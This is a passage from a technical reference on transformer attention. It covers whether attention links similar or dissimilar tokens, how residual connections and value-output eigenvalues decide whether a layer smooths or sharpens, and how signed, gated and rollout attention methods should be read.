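Most of these attention measurements rely on object labels, so they don't show whether the linked representations are close. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) measured closeness directly for one important kind of link, between patches and the class token. Many vision transformers have this extra token, which gathers information about the whole image from the patches. The study compared class tokens with patches at several points in each layer, averaging over 1,000 images.

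Attention made the class token and the patches more similar, as expected. The normalisation before the next attention step then reduced their cosine similarity to around zero, and in standard DINOv2 and DeiT-III it became clearly negative. The similarity among patches stayed positive and fell only slightly. So when the head computes its scores, the class token differs from the patches it collects information from. This is close to a direct measurement of heterophilous mixing, although the study compared the class token with all patches and did not weight them by attention.

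Normalisation can separate the class token from patches because it multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor as well as rescaling the whole representation. Marouani and colleagues found that some coordinates were large for patches and almost zero for the class token, or the reverse, especially in deeper layers. A learned factor can therefore amplify or shrink such a coordinate for one kind of token with little effect on the other.

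The researchers also trained a model with separate normalisation weights for the two kinds of token, which made these linked tokens even less alike. This improved the patch representations, raising the average image segmentation score from 64.5 to 65.6. Accuracy on classification, the class token's main task, fell slightly, from 85.4% to 85.1%.

### Symmetric and directional matrices

Researchers haven't repeated the odd-one-out test in language models, where there are no obvious objects to use as labels. But there is broad evidence on a related property of these models' query-key matrices, their symmetry. A query-key matrix M is symmetric if token i's score against token j always equals j's score against i. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) shows how training affects this symmetry.

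Whenever token j helps predict token i, training adds a multiple of the outer product x_iᵀx_j to M. Encoder models such as BERT learn to predict missing tokens from context on both sides, so each token in a pair can help predict the other. The two updates are roughly transposes of each other, which makes M more symmetric. Decoder models, which generate text, only use earlier tokens to predict later ones. According to the theory, this produces a few columns of M with unusually large values. Since columns correspond to the attended token's coordinates, a few of those coordinates have an outsized effect on the score.

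To test the theory, Saponati and colleagues split each matrix into a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2, and compared their sizes. They also compared the total size of unusually large rows with that of unusually large columns. Matrices were more symmetric in encoders and more directional in decoders. This held across many model families, including BERT, GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral, and in vision and audio as well as text. The team found the same difference in 12-layer models it trained from scratch.

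But a symmetric matrix doesn't have to give similar tokens high scores. The matrix of zeros and 3s is symmetric, yet it links two perpendicular tokens. In a symmetric matrix, each pair of directions can be chosen to coincide or to point in opposite directions, so some pairs can raise the score when tokens are alike and others when they differ. The antisymmetric part is easier to interpret because it adds nothing to a token's score against itself. Swapping two tokens flips the sign of its contribution, but swapping a token with itself changes nothing, so that contribution must be zero. The results for encoders and decoders therefore concern the direction of attention, and any conclusion about likeness is an inference.

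### When queries and keys share a projection

The strongest argument for treating attention as similarity comes from models that use one matrix for both queries and keys. Each token i then has a single vector p_i for matching, and its score with token j is the dot product p_i · p_j. If these models perform as well as ordinary ones, pairings between different properties can't be essential to performance.

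In *Reformer*, Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya (2020) designed a form of attention that uses less compute by only comparing tokens with similar vectors. This is much easier if queries and keys are the same, so they used one projection for both. Sharing the projection didn't hurt performance in their experiments, even when they also scaled all the keys to the same length. But a vector's dot product with itself is almost always larger than its dot product with another token's vector, so they had to stop tokens from attending to themselves unless there was nothing else to attend to.

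Even this kind of attention can link unlike tokens, because they only have to be similar after the projection. In one of the team's tests, a one-layer model with shared projections copied a sequence of 511 random symbols with almost perfect accuracy. To predict the next symbol, the model has to attend to a position in the first copy that usually contains a different symbol from the current one. No earlier layer has recorded which token came before each position, so the match presumably depends on position. The projection most likely discards the symbols and keeps whatever the two positions have in common.

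Sharing a projection does make some pairings harder. In the sequence A B C A, suppose that the shared projection adds each token's own identity to that of the token before it, again with a strength of 5. The second A now scores 5 against the first A, 5 against B, 5 against C and 10 against itself. B no longer stands out. C ties with it because C came just before the second A, and a symmetric score can't distinguish a key that follows the query's token from a key that precedes it. Masking self-attention removes the 10, but breaking the tie would take further information, such as position.

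Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, found that the cost depends on the task. With a shared projection, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 71.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.0% to 44.7% on CIFAR-100, two standard image datasets. On tasks that involve rearranging a list of digits, it fell:

| Task | Separate projections | Shared projection for queries and keys |
|---|---|---|
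| Reverse the list | 52.9% | 47.5% |
| Sort the list | 75.3% | 69.1% |
| Swap its two halves | 52.4% | 47.1% |
| Copy the list | 99.1% | 99.4% |

With an added positional term that made the attention scores asymmetric, accuracy rose to 77.0% on sorting and 53.0% on swapping, slightly above the ordinary model's. This suggests that symmetry caused much of the loss of accuracy.

Kayyam and colleagues advise against a shared projection for language modelling, concluding that it "breaks attention directionality", which seems to contradict the *Reformer* result. Their explanation is incomplete, since they also point out that the mask on later tokens already makes attention asymmetric in these models. Some of the disagreement may come from how the two papers handle tokens attending to themselves. Kayyam and colleagues observed that tokens did this strongly and tried to correct it by rescaling the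 scores, without consistent success, whereas Kitaev and colleagues prohibited it in *Reformer*. Neither paper tests the effect of this difference on its own.

### Finding the features behind a score

A score is one number, so it doesn't show which properties produced it. Three recent methods use its bilinear form to break it down. If each representation is a sum of parts, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a query-side part with a key-side part. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the parts.

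Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, separate position from content. They divide the representation of each patch into three parts:

- the mean over all images and positions
- the position part, which is the mean for that position minus the overall mean
- the content part, which is everything left over

They then combine this with the singular value decomposition to measure how strongly each pair of directions responds to each part. For example, a pair might link content on the query side to position on the key side.

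To check the separation, the researchers trained linear probes to recover a patch's coordinates. The probes succeeded almost perfectly on the full representations in early layers, but did no better than chance on the content part in any layer. Across 5,000 images, interactions involving content accounted for most of the scores' strength in both a supervised ViT and DINOv2, though DINOv2 relied more than the supervised ViT on links between content and position. Each pair of directions tended to specialise in one type of interaction.

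In both models, the two directions of a pair were closely aligned in early layers and nearly perpendicular in deep ones, which agrees with the trend in Pan and colleagues. Many pairs in the supervised model even pointed in opposite directions. This confirmation is useful but comes from only two models. The method also can't show which content matters, since "content" includes everything that varies between images, and the researchers didn't test their interpretation by changing the scores.

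Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a specific property that they want to locate. For each query q, they collect keys that match it in that property and keys that don't, keeping other properties the same as far as possible. They then compute

ΔC = E[qᵀk | match] − E[qᵀk | no match]

where E is the average over many examples. Interactions that don't depend on the chosen property cancel out. A singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the directions that carry the property in queries and in keys, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions it occupies.

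The team first tested the method on small heads that had to retrieve an item using two hidden variables. Queries and keys encoded the same variables through different random matrices, so a head had to learn the correspondence between them. The method recovered the right number of dimensions when the head had enough room for both variables. When it didn't, the head represented them in overlapping directions and the method could not separate them.

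Lee and colleagues studied attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that pick out items of a requested category from a list. In Llama, each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, took up a single dimension. Queries and keys for the same category lined up in this space, but the direction of greatest variation separated queries from keys. A request for fruit can therefore match a fruit in the list even though their vectors are not close. When the team swapped the category components of two keys, much of the attention moved from one item to the other, far more than when they swapped components along the same number of random directions.

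They also looked at prompts that place nine objects in lettered boxes and ask where one of them is. Some heads find the right box partly by the object's identity, which took up 9 or 10 dimensions, and partly by its order in the list, which took up 2 or 3. Exchanging both components moved most of the attention to another box. Since the score is linear in the query, the team could also divide it into a part due to identity, a part due to order and an unexplained remainder. The remainder is useful because it shows how much of the score the chosen features miss. The main drawback is that researchers have to know which features to look for. If two features overlap, the split also depends on which one they remove first.

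Kamath and colleagues learn features instead of choosing them in advance. They train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each representation as a sum of a few learned features, a constant and an error term. They then multiply out the attention score to get a contribution from each pair of features, and rank the contributions by size. They also calculate how much each head carries between features, so they can focus on heads that affect the answer.

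On a prompt that asks whether a banana is yellow, the team found two sets of heads that attend from the colour to "banana". In the first set, which they call concordance heads, "yellow" and "banana" features raise the attention score, while "red" and "banana" features lower it. Discordance heads do the reverse, so they attend most strongly when the properties don't fit. The query-key matrices have mostly positive eigenvalues in concordance heads and mostly negative ones in discordance heads. A negative eigenvalue means that two tokens with the same component along that direction lower each other's score, so discordance heads have a built-in tendency to give mismatches higher scores.

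Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones on the query side moved attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. In both cases, high attention can mean that two things agree or that they conflict, depending on the head.

When the model gives the French opposite of "petit", the important heads pair "opposite" features on the query side with "adjective" features on the key side. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model predict "petit" itself or synonyms such as "faible". In a multiple-choice question, heads attend to "correct answer" features on one option, and moving those features to another option can change the model's choice.

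These case studies cover only one model. Their method explains scores, but a token's attention weight also depends on the scores of other tokens, and researchers have to find the important ones by hand. Error terms sometimes obscure the next step in the explanation. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to position, which affects the score but doesn't appear in the representations that the features describe.

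### A simple check for likeness

None of these methods directly reports whether a head prefers tokens that are close to the one attending. The following check does so, but it is this reference's own suggestion and not an established measure. For token i, compute

Σ_j A_ij c_ij − (1/n) Σ_j c_ij

where A_ij is the attention weight, c_ij is the cosine similarity between x_i − μ and x_j − μ, μ is the mean representation at that layer, and n is the number of tokens that i can attend to. A positive result means that the head favours tokens similar to i, and a negative result means that it favours dissimilar ones.

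Suppose a head gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to tokens with cosines of −0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The weighted average cosine is −0.14 + 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.05, and the plain mean is 0.4. Subtracting the plain mean from the weighted average gives −0.35, a clear preference for unlike tokens. The weighted average alone would suggest no preference because it is close to zero.

Subtracting μ matters because the representations in a transformer tend to share a large component, which makes even random pairs look similar. Pan and colleagues found this in every model they examined, and the models appeared less biased towards similar tokens once the researchers took it into account. In the example, suppose that each centred representation has length 1 and that the shared component is perpendicular to all of them and has length 3. The uncentred cosines are then 0.88, 0.95 and 0.99. The weighted average is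 0.905 and the plain mean is 0.94, so the same preference now gives a difference of −0.035 instead of −0.35, which is easy to miss.

Softmax gives another reason to centre the attended tokens. Since x_j = μ + (x_j − μ), the score contains the term x_i M μᵀ, which is the same for every j. Adding the same number to every score in a row doesn't change the weights, so a head can only choose between tokens by how they differ from the mean. The attending token's common component doesn't cancel, because it can create a general preference for certain keys.

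A few choices affect the result:

- The mean should come from a large sample of texts or images. If someone centres only two tokens on their own mean, their cosine is always −1.
- The representations should be those that enter the query and key projections, after normalisation, because that step can change similarity a great deal.
- It is best to leave out the attending token itself and rescale the remaining weights, since its cosine of 1 would otherwise raise both averages.
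- The first token of a text often attracts attention whatever its content, so it is worth computing the result with and without it.

The check measures closeness between full representations, so an induction head and a discordance head could get the same negative score for different reasons. Finding the reason would still require identifying the features involved. The result also doesn't show whether the head then makes the tokens more alike.

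## Why attention weights do not show whether a layer blends or separates tokens

For the simplified update X + AXW, one can calculate exactly how the attention matrix A and the value-output matrix W combine to blend or separate tokens.

### The factor 1 + aw

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The derivation takes one eigenvector from each matrix:

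- v, a pattern across tokens (one number per token), with Av = av
- u, a direction in feature space (one number per coordinate), with uW = wu

Suppose that the representations consist of this pattern in this direction, so X = vu. Then

X + AXW = vu + (Av)(uW) = vu + (av)(wu) = (1 + aw)X

The layer multiplies the pattern by 1 + aw. Other representations are sums of such terms, each with its own factor.

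Because the rows of A sum to one, a pattern with the same number for every token always has a = 1. This is the part that the tokens have in common, and the layer multiplies it by 1 + w. If all the attention weights are positive, the other eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value, and their patterns carry the differences between tokens. The layer smooths a difference if |1 + aw| is less than |1 + w|, and sharpens it if |1 + aw| is greater. For real eigenvalues, this gives a simple rule:

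- A positive w always smooths.
- A w between −2/(1 + a) and 0 sharpens.
- A w below −2/(1 + a) smooths again, because the layer reverses the common part and makes it large.

Take two tokens with one number each, x = (3, 1), and

A = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.25, 0.75]]

The common pattern (1, 1) has a = 1 and the difference pattern (1, −1) has a = 0.5. Since x is 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), the results are:

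| w | Factor for the common part | Factor for the difference | Tokens after the update | Gap divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the update) | | | (3, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | (5.5, 2.5) | 0.75 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | (1.75, 0.25) | 1.5 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | (−2, −2) | 0 |

The attention matrix is the same throughout. The gap has to be compared with the mean because its absolute size can mislead. With w = 1, the gap grows from 2 to 3, but the mean grows faster.

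In an actual model, W has many eigenvalues, so one head can smooth in some directions and sharpen in others. Each head in the 2017 base model works with 64 of the 512 numbers, so at least 448 independent directions have w = 0. The head leaves the tokens' components along those directions unchanged.

The derivation has several conditions:

- It covers one head. The matrices of different heads rarely share eigenvectors, so their factors don't combine neatly.
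- It treats A as fixed. That is exact within a layer, since the model computes A before the update, but not across layers.
- Both matrices need a full set of eigenvectors. Their eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case the sign rule for w no longer applies.
- If A isn't symmetric, its patterns can overlap, so the factors don't fully determine how far apart the tokens are after a single layer.
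- It leaves out normalisation and the feed-forward block.

In models that generate text, the mask on later tokens makes A triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each a is then the share of attention that a token gives itself. How the token divides the rest of its attention affects the patterns but not their factors.

### Dirichlet energy

Graph researchers reached the same factor from a different direction. Di Giovanni, Rowbottom and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding convolution on graphs via energies*, asked whether simple graph networks can only smooth, as many people believed. They start from the Dirichlet energy, which measures how much linked nodes differ:

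E = ½ Σ ‖f_i/√d_i − f_j/√d_j‖²

The sum runs over linked pairs in both orders, f_i is the representation of node i, and d_i is the number of neighbours that node has. The energy is higher when neighbours differ more. One can split any set of representations into patterns with different frequencies λ, where a higher λ means more variation across edges. Each λ equals 1 − a, so the most heterophilous patterns have the lowest a.

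The raw energy has the same problem as the absolute gap. With the example's A as edge weights, the energy starts at 1, rises to 2.25 when w = 1 and falls to 0.56 when w = −0.5. Di Giovanni and colleagues therefore divide it by the total squared size of the representations. The normalised energy starts at 0.10, falls to 0.06 when w = 1 and rises to 0.18 when w = −0.5.

They call a network low-frequency-dominant if its normalised energy approaches zero with depth, and high-frequency-dominant if it approaches its maximum. For a linear network that repeats one symmetric W, they prove that the outcome depends on the eigenvalues of W and the graph. If each step is small enough, the network is high-frequency-dominant when the most negative eigenvalue of W, multiplied by λ_max − 1, is larger in magnitude than the most positive one. Both extremes lose information because a single pattern eventually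 dominates all the others.

Negative eigenvalues of W act like negative edges. Along a direction with eigenvalue w = −0.5, AXW equals −0.5AX, which is what a network with w = 0.5 would compute if every edge weight changed sign. Some networks designed for heterophily learn negative edge weights explicitly, but an ordinary network can get the same effect from W while all its edge weights stay positive.

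The sign of w can affect whether a layer blends or separates tokens only if the layer has a residual connection. Without one, the factor is aw instead of 1 + aw, and the sign of w affects all patterns equally. In the example, w = 1 would give (2.5, 1.5) and w = −0.5 would give (−1.25, −0.75). In both cases, the gap between the two values is half the size of their mean. Di Giovanni and colleagues prove that the linear network without a residual connection always ends up low-frequency-dominant, except on bipartite graphs, where the nodes form two groups and every edge crosses between them.

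In their experiments, a linear network with a residual connection and symmetric weights beat a standard GCN on all six heterophilous datasets, for example by 51.0% to 42.8% on Squirrel. These are the flawed 2020 benchmarks, so the accuracies are weak evidence. The trained weights are more informative:

| Dataset | Edge homophily | Largest positive eigenvalue relative to largest negative | Final normalised energy relative to initial |
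|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Chameleon | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Pubmed | 0.80 | 2.43 | 0.35 |
| Cora | 0.81 | 9.58 | 0.19 |

As the theory predicts, negative eigenvalues dominated on the two heterophilous graphs and positive ones on the two homophilous graphs. But the normalised energy fell on all four graphs, so even the networks with mostly negative eigenvalues smoothed overall, though less than the others. Of nine trained networks run to great depth, seven ended in the smoothing regime and two in the sharpening regime.

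The same W also applies to every edge. Hou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploring Heterophily in Graph-level Tasks* that this makes small structures inside a graph, such as functional groups in a molecule, harder to find, because nodes within the structure should become alike while those at its boundary should become different. On synthetic graphs and a set of 6,714 molecules, a network that adaptively combines several filters did better than the network of Di Giovanni and colleagues. A transformer is less constrained because it has many heads and recomputes its attention for every input, but within one ordinary head the sign of w still depends on the direction, not on the particular link.

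### Oversmoothing in transformers

The graph theorems assume symmetric matrices, which attention rarely provides. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, analyse the transformer update directly. Oversmoothing is the tendency of representations to become more and more alike with depth, and they distinguish three versions of it:

- Input convergence: all tokens approach the same vector. They measure this by dividing the size of the tokens' differences from their mean by the size of the mean.
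- Angle convergence: the average cosine similarity between tokens approaches 1.
- Rank collapse: all tokens end up as multiples of one vector. The multiples can differ in size and sign.

Input convergence implies the other two, but rank collapse can happen without either of them.

Dovonon and colleagues assume that all attention weights are positive, which excludes causal masks, and that every layer uses the same A and W. As depth grows, the pattern with the largest |1 + aw| dominates. If a = 1 for that pattern, all three kinds of oversmoothing occur. If a is instead the smallest eigenvalue of A, the tokens don't converge to one vector or one angle, but their rank still collapses. Rank collapse can be avoided only if several patterns tie for the largest |1 + aw| and further conditions hold. Without the residual connection, all three kinds of oversmoothing always occur.

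One corollary depends only on the eigenvalues of W. If they all lie in [−1, 0), the pattern with the smallest a dominates. If they are all positive, the common pattern dominates. The team used this to build models that should smooth or sharpen. They wrote W as VΛV⁻¹, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and restricted the eigenvalues during training to [0, 1] for smoothing or [−1, 0] for sharpening.

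The restriction worked best on a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, where it moved all three measures in the expected direction. In a BERT-style language model, it affected only some of the measures. On ImageNet, it had little effect on input or angle convergence. The attention layers of the "sharpening" model even lowered the ratio of differences to mean slightly, by 0.05, while those of the "smoothing" model raised it by 0.04.

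The learned factors in the normalisation before attention may be part of the explanation. If they are negative, they reverse the sign of W's input, so a layer designed to sharpen will smooth. The researchers confirmed this reversal by applying simplified layers to an image 128 times. The eigenvalues of W alone are therefore not a reliable guide to what a full transformer layer does, although one can multiply the learned factors into W before calculating the eigenvalues.

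Whether a layer appears to blend tokens depends on both the model and the measure. Four pretrained ImageNet models became smoother with depth, a small CIFAR-100 model became less smooth, and the language model alternated. In the language model, the attention layers raised the ratio of differences to mean by 0.99, which suggests sharpening, but also raised the average cosine similarity by 0.26, which suggests smoothing. The two measures can disagree because tokens with very large representations have more influence on the ratio than on the cosine similarity.

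### The case for attention as a low-pass filter

Several researchers have argued that attention inevitably smooths. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *p-Laplacian Transformer*, describe self-attention as a low-pass filter, an operation that keeps what neighbouring points share and suppresses their differences. They conclude that self-attention is unsuited to heterophilous relations, which link unlike tokens, such as adjacent words with different parts of speech.

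Arguments that attention blends tokens rely partly on a 2022 theorem by Peihao Wang and colleagues, which shows that repeatedly multiplying a signal by the same softmax matrix A removes everything except the part common to all tokens. The theorem is correct, but it covers only powers of A. Each multiplication by A scales each pattern across tokens (an eigenvector of A) by its eigenvalue a, and the common pattern survives because its eigenvalue is 1. Adding a residual connection and a weight matrix W with negative eigenvalues w changes the factor to 1 + aw, so the common pattern no longer has to outlast the others.

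Nguyen and colleagues also derive attention as one step of a procedure that reduces the differences between value vectors, the vectors that tokens transmit. They choose the step size so that each token's old vector cancels out, which removes the residual connection and leaves only the weighted average. The derivation also assumes that queries and keys are identical, and the researchers introduce separate ones only at the end, so the proof that the step reduces differences doesn't cover ordinary attention.

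A weighted average of the transmitted vectors usually varies less between tokens than the vectors themselves. But the layer then adds this average to the tokens' old representations, and if the average points against the component those representations share, the tokens become less alike.

Older results on rank collapse are similarly divided. According to Dovonon and colleagues, Dong and colleagues (2021) proved that attention without residual connections collapses extremely fast, and that some models with them avoid this. Noci and colleagues (2022) found that collapse can still happen with residual connections unless the model scales them properly. They assumed uniform attention, which is plausible before training. Under uniform attention, every difference between tokens has a = 0 and passes through unchanged, while a random W adds a vector to the common part, making it longer on average.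 An untrained model can therefore smooth even though its W isn't biased toward positive eigenvalues. This doesn't show what the model will do after training.

To counteract smoothing, Nguyen and colleagues multiply each attention weight by ‖v_i − v_j‖^(p−2), where v_i and v_j are the value vectors of the two tokens. With p = 2.5, links between unlike tokens count for more, and with p = 1.5 they count for less. Using both kinds of head raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.0% to 72.8% and improved perplexity on WikiText-103 from 34.1 to 33.5. These small gains suggest that distance between value vectors is useful information, but the experiments don't test whether ordinary attention can sharpen differences between tokens.

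In some designs, links do smooth tokens together. Venkatasubramanian, Moushegian and colleagues (2026) study "consensus", a replacement for attention that moves each token's projected representation towards those of its neighbours. Each link has a positive-definite weight matrix, so it pulls the pair together in every direction unless the step is so large that they overshoot. They found that this makes training stable over a wider range of learning rates. Standard attention does not constrain W in this way.

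### Attention with negative weights

Newer models often change the attention formula itself. To compare the variants, it helps to write W as the product of a value matrix W_V, which produces the transmitted vectors, and an output matrix W_O, which maps them back into the representation. In each case, token j adds the following to token i:

| Variant | What token j adds to token i |
|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | A_ij x_j W_V W_O |
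| Difference of two softmaxes | (A_ij − λB_ij) x_j W_V W_O |
| One gate per head | g_i A_ij x_j W_V W_O |
| One gate per coordinate | A_ij x_j W_V diag(g_i) W_O |

Here B is a second attention matrix, λ is a learned number, and g_i is a gate between 0 and 1 (or a list of such gates) computed from token i.

*Differential Transformer* (2024) introduced the second variant to cancel the attention that both matrices give to irrelevant tokens. If a token's weights are 0.6 and 0.4 in the first matrix and 0.1 and 0.9 in the second, and λ is 0.5, subtracting λ times the second matrix from the first gives 0.55 and −0.05. The weights now sum to 1 − λ instead of one, so they can't be read as shares of the token's attention.

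Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained a model of this kind and found that a substantial fraction of tokens received negative weights. These negative weights generally became larger relative to the others in higher layers. The model's attention weights were also less sparse than ordinary ones in most layers, which is evidence against the idea that the subtraction mainly removes irrelevant tokens. On a sentence where the model has to name the right person out of two, it gave the wrong name a negative weight, whereas ordinary attention gave that name a high positive weight. Kong and colleagues argue that ordinary attention relies on the value-output matrix to filter out such tokens.

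A negative weight looks like direct evidence that a head separates two tokens, but it isn't. Reversing the signs of both the attention weights and W leaves their product unchanged:

(−A)X(−W) = AXW

A negative weight combined with a negative eigenvalue has the same effect as a positive weight combined with a positive eigenvalue. Within a head, tokens with the same content but weights of opposite sign contribute in opposite ways, but the signs don't show which of these tokens the head blends with the attending token.

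Kong and colleagues also added the subtraction to existing models with a method called DEX, which keeps the softmax weights and subtracts a learned projection of a head's output from that output. Because this happens after the attention weights are applied, the weights in the attention map all remain positive and the subtraction isn't visible there. DEX raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 11 benchmarks from 60.2 to 64.2, although about nine-tenths of the gain came from two of them.

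Cog Attention, which *Integral Transformer* (2025) describes, also produces signed weights, but does so by applying softmax to the absolute values of the scores and then restoring their signs. A strong mismatch therefore gets a large negative weight instead of the near-zero weight ordinary softmax would give it. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) reports that transformers also train well when attention weights include negative numbers and rows don't sum exactly to one.

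*Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) uses signed weights in a model that is easier to interpret. A Backpack model gives each word several "sense vectors" and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. This model applies no normalisation after the sum, so the prediction scores are linear in the sense vectors, and a negative weight subtracts exactly what a positive weight of the same size would have added. Readers still need the sense vector to tell which words become less likely.

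Ye, Dong and colleagues designed *Differential Transformer V2* for large production models. It computes a separate λ for each token and head, and it drops the normalisation of each head's output, which they found could destabilise long training runs. Because λ now varies, the rows of the combined matrix have different sums. A pattern that assigns every token the same number is therefore generally no longer an eigenvector, and the simple comparison between 1 + aw and 1 + w no longer applies.

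### Gated attention

Softmax makes each token's attention weights sum to 1, even when a head has nothing useful to add. Models often put the surplus weight on the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. If every token attended only to the first one, the head would add the same vector, x_1W, to all of them and leave the differences between them unchanged. If that vector were close to zero, the largest weights in the attention map would have almost no effect.

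In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested gates that let attention heads contribute less. They compared more than 30 variants on models with up to 15 billion parameters and trained some of the models on 3.5 trillion tokens. The best variant multiplied each coordinate of a head's output by its own gate. In the 15-billion-parameter model, it reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Using one gate per head did almost as well, reducing the attention share to 7.3% and perplexity to 5.79.

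*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the gate acts after softmax, so the rows of the attention matrix still sum to one. The matrix therefore shows how a head divides its contribution between tokens, but not how large that contribution is. The average gate value in the best variant was 0.116, and at that value an attention weight of 0.5 contributes as much as an ungated weight of 0.058.

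When each head has one gate, as in *SlimQwen* (2026), it's easy to correct for this by multiplying each row by its gate. Some models instead add a learned constant to the denominator of softmax, so the weights sum to less than one. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to a single gate on ordinary softmax and doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. Neither method can turn a positive contribution into a negative one.

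Separate gates for each coordinate can switch a head from sharpening to smoothing, even though all the gates are positive. Suppose W_V copies a token's single number into two coordinates, and W_O adds the first and subtracts 1.5 times the second. Without gates, w = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which sharpened the two tokens in the example. With gates of 0.9 and 0.1, w = 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, so the same head with the same attention weights smooths them. Since each token computes its own gates, a head can push some tokens towards the tokens they attend to and others away. This follows from the algebra, but Qiu and colleagues didn't measure how often it happens.

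*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) examines why a gate removes sinks instead of shrinking everything evenly. It describes a sink as a direction that a heavily attended token imposes on the outputs of many others, and reports that gated models develop much less of this shared direction during training. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the evidence on gates covers only full softmax attention and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, whereas newer models often use other architectures and longer texts.

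### Layers without an attention matrix

Some released models use gates, but often alongside layers that have no attention weights. In Qwen3.5-2B, according to *TokenGate* (2026), six of the 24 layers use full attention with a sigmoid gate on the output. The other 18 are Gated DeltaNet layers, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a larger model with the same three-to-one ratio. Its attention layers become sparse late in training, so each token attends only to selected blocks of text.

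A Gated DeltaNet layer stores each token's value under a key. Before it writes a new value, it estimates what the memory already holds for that key and writes only the difference. We can still calculate how much an earlier token contributes to a later output, but the contribution can be negative. Suppose a layer stores value v_1 under the key (1, 0) and then v_2 under (0.71, 0.71), at full strength and without decay. Reading the memory with the query (0, 1) gives about 0.71v_2 − 0.5v_1. The weight on v_1 is negative, even though the query is orthogonal to the first key, because the two keys overlap and the second write subtracted part of v_1.

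Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also replaces the single residual path with four parallel branches, which each layer reads through a gate. The layer no longer adds AXW to a single X, so the factor 1 + aw doesn't apply directly. Researchers would have to compare the representations before and after such a layer to find out whether it blends or separates tokens.

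## Attention rollout: what it multiplies and what it leaves out

Attention rollout uses only the attention matrices, so it leaves out the factor 1 + aw and can't show whether a layer blends or separates tokens.

### The algorithm

Abnar and Zuidema calculate rollout in three steps:

1. Average the attention matrices of all the heads in a layer, which gives one matrix A per layer.
2. Mix it half-and-half with the identity matrix: Â = 0.5A + 0.5I. The identity stands for the residual connection, and the halves keep each row's sum at one.
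3. Multiply the results across layers, with the last layer on the left: R = Â_L ⋯ Â_2 Â_1.

Row i of R gives the estimated share of each input token in the final representation of token i. If a classifier predicts from a class token, that token's row becomes the heat map.

Take two tokens and two layers, with these matrices after the second step:

Â_1 = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.1, 0.9]] and Â_2 = [[0.7, 0.3], [0.3, 0.7]]

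Their product is R = [[0.59, 0.41], [0.31, 0.69]]. According to rollout, 41% of the first token's final representation comes from the second token. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, rollout computes each entry by multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products. Here, the second token's content can move to the first token in layer 1 and stay there (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14), or stay put in layer 1 and move in layer 2 (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27).

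Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow between an input token and a later position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the same entry would be 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Flow is much slower than rollout on long texts because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens instead of the square.

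### The original evaluation

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They then compared each method's ranking of the input tokens with two other measures of importance, blank-out and input gradients. Blank-out replaces each token in turn with a placeholder and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. Input gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token. The table gives average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

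| Method | Correlation with blank-out | Correlation with input gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout through all six layers | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow through all six layers | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Rollout did much better than the last layer's attention weights, but hardly better than the first layer's. On DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model tested on the sentiment of film reviews, no method's scores had a correlation above 0.14 with input gradients. The researchers advised caution in interpreting the results because the methods make many simplifying assumptions.

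### What rollout assumes

Five of these assumptions matter most when tokens differ. Several studies have tested individual assumptions, but they didn't sort links by how alike the tokens were, so the claim that the errors are worse for unlike tokens is an inference from the algebra.

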